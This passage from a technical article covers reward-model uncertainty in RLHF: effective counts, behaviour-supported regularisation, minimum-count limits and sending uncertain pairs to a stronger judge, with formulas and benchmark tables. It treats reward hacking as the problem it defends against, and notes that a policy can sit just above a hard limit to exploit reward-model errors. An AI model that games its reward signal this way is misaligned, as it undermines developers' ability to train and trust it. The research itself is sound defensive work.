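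*RewardUQ*'s calibration results on fixed test sets have the same limitation. Most direct tests of optimisation use simpler settings. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting rewards for both kinds of uncertainty reduced reward-hacking incidents by 93.6% in GridWorld, a toy environment where an agent moves around a grid.

### Restricting the policy to covered responses

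A penalty also lowers the rewards of responses that the data cover well. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that this can lead training to a worse policy. Their method leaves the values of covered responses unchanged and gives uncovered ones the lowest possible value.

Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict the next token in its own training responses as well as to score them, and they use these predictions to decide which tokens are supported. A token is unsupported if the model gives it zero probability in its context, and one unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported. A network never outputs exactly zero, so a practical version needs a cutoff. They prove that, with exact values, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

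In a gold-model experiment, the learned reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during ordinary training. The new method kept them rare, and its gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already started to get worse. The method also achieved a higher final gold reward than ensembles of four reward models.

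Support in this sense is much coarser than a count, since a phrase that appears once in the data and one that appears ten thousand times are both supported. Supported text may also lack relevant comparisons, as when both answers in every pair share the feature being judged. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts may have no supported responses.

A penalty distorts well-covered responses by an amount that depends on their counts. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a count of 400 is only 0.05, and if every response had the same count, the penalty would not change their order. The distortion is serious when good responses have counts around 10 or 20. Yu and colleagues make the opposite complaint about methods that restrict the policy, saying that they reject better answers for being slightly unusual. As a compromise, the count can be used to set a hard limit for responses with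 almost no support and a penalty for the rest.

### Minimum counts and stronger judges

A minimum count should depend on the size of the reward difference that matters. To be 95% sure that a response with a predicted advantage of $\Delta$ beats its reference, a developer needs

$$n_{\min} = \frac{4 \times 1.645^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{10.8}{\Delta^2}$$

The minimum is 11 comparisons for an advantage of 1.0 and 43 for 0.5. If the response could be any of 1,000 candidates, the minimums rise to about 61 and 242. A single limit such as 30 is therefore too strict for some decisions and too loose for others.

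Under a hard limit, the policy can settle just above the limit and exploit any reward model errors that remain there. If the limit is 30, for example, a response with an effective sample size of 31 passes without penalty. In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to choose a reward for rejected responses. Giving them the reference's reward removes the incentive to produce them, while a very low reward drives the policy away from all of them, including the good ones.

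Sending these cases to a stronger judge avoids guessing. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons and sent uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. Their reward model takes both responses as input and scores the difference. They chose this design partly because the models in an ensemble can give the same response different rewards and still rank every pair the same way.

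Their uncertainty score is $u = \sqrt{1+10v}$, where $v$ is a last-layer variance with the correct weights $p(1-p)$. Any limit on $u$ is therefore also a limit on the evenly matched count:

$$n = \frac4v = \frac{40}{u^2-1}$$

The table shows their RewardBench results after this conversion. Because the training data include each pair in both orders, the true counts could be as low as half these values.

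| Limit on $u$ | Equivalent minimum count | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 36 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 1.40 | 42 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 1.35 | 49 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 1.30 | 58 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3%, and the judge alone scored 92.3%. Sending fewer than half the pairs to the judge gave most of its improvement over the reward model, and choosing pairs by uncertainty was clearly better than choosing at random. This is probably the closest existing test of a minimum count, although it was not designed for that purpose.

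A minimum that works for one model may not suit another. About 40% of the pairs have counts between 36 and 58, so a small change in the minimum greatly changes the judge's workload. Low counts don't explain all the reward model's mistakes. In the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, style points towards the wrong answer, and the reward model was right only 44.9% of the time. Too little data alone should leave accuracy near 50%, so a bias towards certain styles is a likely cause.

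The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. With a minimum count of about 91, the judge handled 18% of pairs, and the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending random pairs to the judge gave 28.5%. The 95% intervals extend about 2 points in each direction, so these differences could be due to chance.

The stronger judge could also be a person, whose labels can then train the next reward model. In a linear reward model, one new comparison of a response with its reference raises the count by $4p(1-p)$. An evenly matched comparison adds 1, while a comparison with a predicted difference of 3.0 adds only 0.18. Raising the count of the earlier response from 10 to 40 would take about 166 comparisons with its reference. If the goal is to choose between that response and the rival that scored 2.0, comparing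 the two directly would be more efficient, since each label adds about 0.79 to the count for that pair.

### Good answers with little support

A pessimistic penalty can rule out a better answer simply because it is new. In the opening example, the penalty ranks the response that scored 2.0 above the one that scored 3.0. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.64, so without a prior or any selection, the rejected response has a 94% chance of being better.

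That objection is right if a developer is choosing between these two responses alone. It is much weaker if the 3.0 is the highest score among 1,000 equally good candidates, each with a count of 10. That score would exceed the true reward by 2.05 on average, so the true reward would be about 0.95 and the penalty of 2.0 would be almost right. The formula $2/\beta n$ has no term for the number of candidates, so it can't be right in both cases. A developer who generates only a few answers should probably use a milder penalty than one who trains a policy for thousands of steps.

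The harm a mistake could do also matters. Missing a slightly better poem does little harm, while rewarding a new kind of wrong medical advice could affect many users. But if every round of training avoids responses with low counts, developers will never learn which of them are good. They can instead penalise low counts when they train the policy and favour them when they choose responses to label. The bonus of $2/\beta n$ from Hahami and colleagues' optimistic derivation makes sense for labelling, because it selects responses that might be excellent and for which the reward model has little data.

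### What a count adds to a variance

Since $n = 4/v$, a developer can rewrite any rule about counts as a rule about variances. Refusing responses with a count below 25 is the same as refusing those with a variance above 0.16. Training under either rule would produce the same policy, so expressing uncertainty as a count can't by itself reduce overoptimisation.

A count is easy to interpret. A developer can estimate, for example, how many more labels would bring a response above a minimum of 25. A count also exposes errors of scale that a tuned penalty hides. Suppose a reward model gives a variance of 0.04 for a question about maritime law, which implies 100 evenly matched comparisons. If the training data contain only six comparisons on any legal topic, either the model is relying on comparisons from other subjects or the variance is wrong. Examining the comparisons that most influence the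 score would reveal the first problem, and retraining on fresh labels would reveal the second.
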